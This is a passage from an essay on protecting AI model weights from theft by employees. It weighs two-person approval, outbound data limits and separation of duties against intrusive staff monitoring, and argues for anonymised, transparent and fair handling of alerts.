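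With two-person approval, the colleague who approves a copy of the weights should see what will be copied, where it will go and why. The usual weakness is that a busy colleague clicks "approve" without looking. If the approver catches four out of five bad requests, a thief who tries three times has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.8³). Investigating the first refusal would remove most of the advantage of repeated attempts. The company should also choose the approver, because a thief would otherwise ask a friend.

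The Forum also recommends separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person or team controls all of it. For example, an engineer who writes a change to a safety filter should not also be able to deploy it. This helps protect against sabotage, which limits on copying do not prevent.

A strict limit on outbound data can still leave room for research. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a limit of one gigabyte a day on an internal research server would allow more than 160,000 such answers. Sending out two terabytes of weights at that rate would take 2,000 days (about five and a half years). Even if a thief compressed the file to a quarter of its size, sending it would take more than a year. A public-facing server would need a much higher limit, and no limit would prevent research ideas from leaking.

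Access controls that require a second person can also delay urgent work. An engineer whose training run crashes at 3 a.m. may not be able to wait for a colleague to wake up. The company can provide emergency access that lets one person act and immediately alerts others, but if people use it every week, the company will have to investigate.

Supporters of monitoring are right that technical controls miss some threats. Ding had legitimate access to the kind of files he took, and a limit on outbound data will not detect a recorder in a conference room. A company therefore needs some logs and physical checks. But reading everyone's messages would be a poor way to catch what those controls miss, because a careful thief can discuss the plan on a private phone.

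### Support as a deterrent

Employers can also try to give staff fewer reasons to steal. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a 2022 article that draws on research at the Software Engineering Institute, recommends increasing "perceived organisational support", which is employees' belief that their employer values their work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly. Employers can strengthen it with fair pay, flexible hours, helpful supervision and clear criteria for promotion.

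In 2015 the institute began by surveying organisations from an information-sharing group for people who run insider programmes. Organisations with more perceived support had less insider misbehaviour. Support may not have caused the difference, because a well-run company may have both happier staff and better security. The people who run insider programmes may also misjudge how their coworkers feel. Support is also unlikely to deter an agent planted by a foreign service.

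Still, if a company of 3,000 treats everyone decently in the hope of influencing three potential thieves, the other 2,997 people benefit, which is not true of monitoring. For Ellen, the engineer who lost a promotion, clear criteria might have prevented the grievance without anyone assessing her personality.

The article recommends combining controls with support, for example by giving monitored staff more say over their work and providing a confidential grievance procedure alongside penalties for breaking rules.

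### Which signals should a company use?

Security specialists disagree about how much of an employee's private life a company should consider. Some would have monitoring software use pay history, missed promotions and performance reviews as well as logs, and would encourage colleagues to notice money trouble, stress and heavy drinking. This need not include screening applicants for dark personality traits, which a manipulative person can hide in an interview. A more humane form of this approach aims mainly to help people who are struggling, with theft prevention as a side benefit.

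Gelman and colleagues would set much narrower limits, restricting indicators to work-related behaviour and excluding personality traits, protected status and personal activities. They expect this to reduce false alarms and harm to privacy, but they did not test it. They also still want software to use psychological indicators, and do not explain which ones their limits would allow.

The best argument for collecting personal information is that it can give earlier warning. Debts and family trouble appear in the files of many caught insiders, sometimes long before the offence, so a company that ignores such problems might miss a chance to act.

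Knowing about an engineer's debts would rarely change what a security team should do. If an engineer sends part of the model weights to a private server, the team should act whether or not she is in debt. If she is in debt and has copied nothing, the team has nothing to investigate, and an offer of help would be more useful. Her debts might affect a borderline case, such as a large copy with no obvious purpose, but the analyst would usually learn more from a work order. A resignation is also more informative than debt, and the company already knows about it.

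A company can leave personal problems to managers and limit its monitoring software to tracking files and access. Managers should tell the security team only about threats to do harm. If staff learn that talking to a manager about money raised a colleague's risk score, they will probably stop telling managers about their own debts.

### Safeguards for the monitoring that remains

Before its software flags an engineer for making an unusual copy of model weights, a company should have told the engineer what it records, why, and how long it keeps the data. Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes to work where monitoring was more transparent, with a correlation of 0.24 across 13 samples. There were too few studies to tell whether transparency also reduces stress.

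Gelman and colleagues think that telling staff about monitoring could make careless staff more careful but push determined thieves towards flash drives and private cloud storage. The company can block both on sensitive machines, and it can explain its monitoring without revealing the score that triggers an alert.

The analyst should see a code instead of Ellen's name until the evidence reaches an agreed threshold. In the earlier example, a test flagged 153 people in a company of 3,000. If work orders explained 135 of those flags, the analyst could close them without learning who they were about, and would see only 18 names. Hiding names works less well in a team of four, where the work itself may identify the person, so the company should also record who reveals a name and why.

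Ellen's security data should not reach the people who decide her pay. Gelman and colleagues describe how the British bank Barclays introduced software that gave managers anonymous figures on how long staff worked at their desks, and later extended it to track individuals. Keeping security data separate from performance review might also reduce stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave feedback, and −0.02 when it did not. This evidence is indirect, because most of the research concerns performance monitoring, but it suggests that people find monitoring more stressful when it comes with feedback on their performance.

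If the copy still looks suspicious, someone who did not build the case should decide what to do. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends that investigators look for evidence against their suspicions as well as for them. Here, they could check whether a scheduled training run needed the copy.

Before the company takes any lasting action, it should tell Ellen what it thinks she did and let her answer. A guilty engineer might use the warning to destroy evidence or finish the theft, so the company can first secure the logs and pause Ellen's access to the weights for a few hours. It should also check her answer promptly, since Google checked Ding's too late.

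If Ellen's explanation is correct, the company should delete the case file or remove her name from it, so that the next analyst doesn't mistake an explained alert for the start of a pattern. An anonymous record of what caused the false alarm is enough to improve the software. If the company doesn't have time to handle every alert this fairly, it is probably generating too many.

### Four measures compared

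The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the company already restricts access to its weights.

| Measure | Benefit | Intrusion | Milder substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging access to weights | High: records who opened or copied the most valuable files | Low: covers one part of a person's work | None that does the same job, though restricting access means fewer people to log |
| Reading all messages | Moderate at best: may expose careless thieves | Very high: reveals the private lives of staff and the people who write to them | Scanning outgoing messages for passwords, code and parts of the weights |
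| Scoring mood | Low: most unhappy people steal nothing | Very high: tries to infer what people feel | Anonymous staff surveys and a grievance procedure |
| Checking finances | Low for most staff, perhaps moderate for the few who can copy weights | High: debts can reveal illness, divorce or family trouble | Declarations of outside income and confidential help with debt |

Logging access to the weights is easily worth the burden on staff. Ravid and colleagues treat monitoring work tasks as the least invasive, and monitoring private thoughts, feelings and personal email as the most invasive. An access log can also help an innocent engineer, for example by showing that she never opened a file she is accused of leaking.

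Reading all messages might well catch a thief, but the company would also have to read the jokes, quarrels and medical news of thousands of people. Scanning outgoing messages for company secrets would find some of the same evidence and leave most conversations unread.

Using software to score engineers' mood from their writing is the hardest kind of monitoring to justify. Engineers who know about it can write more cheerfully. An anonymous survey would give managers a better idea of which teams are unhappy, without treating anyone as a suspect.

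The case for financial checks is less clear. Someone deep in debt may be easier to bribe, so a check could be reasonable for the few people who can copy the weights, as part of their deeper vetting. But a credit report doesn't list bribes, and a well-paid spy might have excellent credit. Asking these employees to declare any outside jobs and income would be more useful. If Ding had left his secret posts off such a declaration, the false answer would have given Google a specific reason to investigate him.
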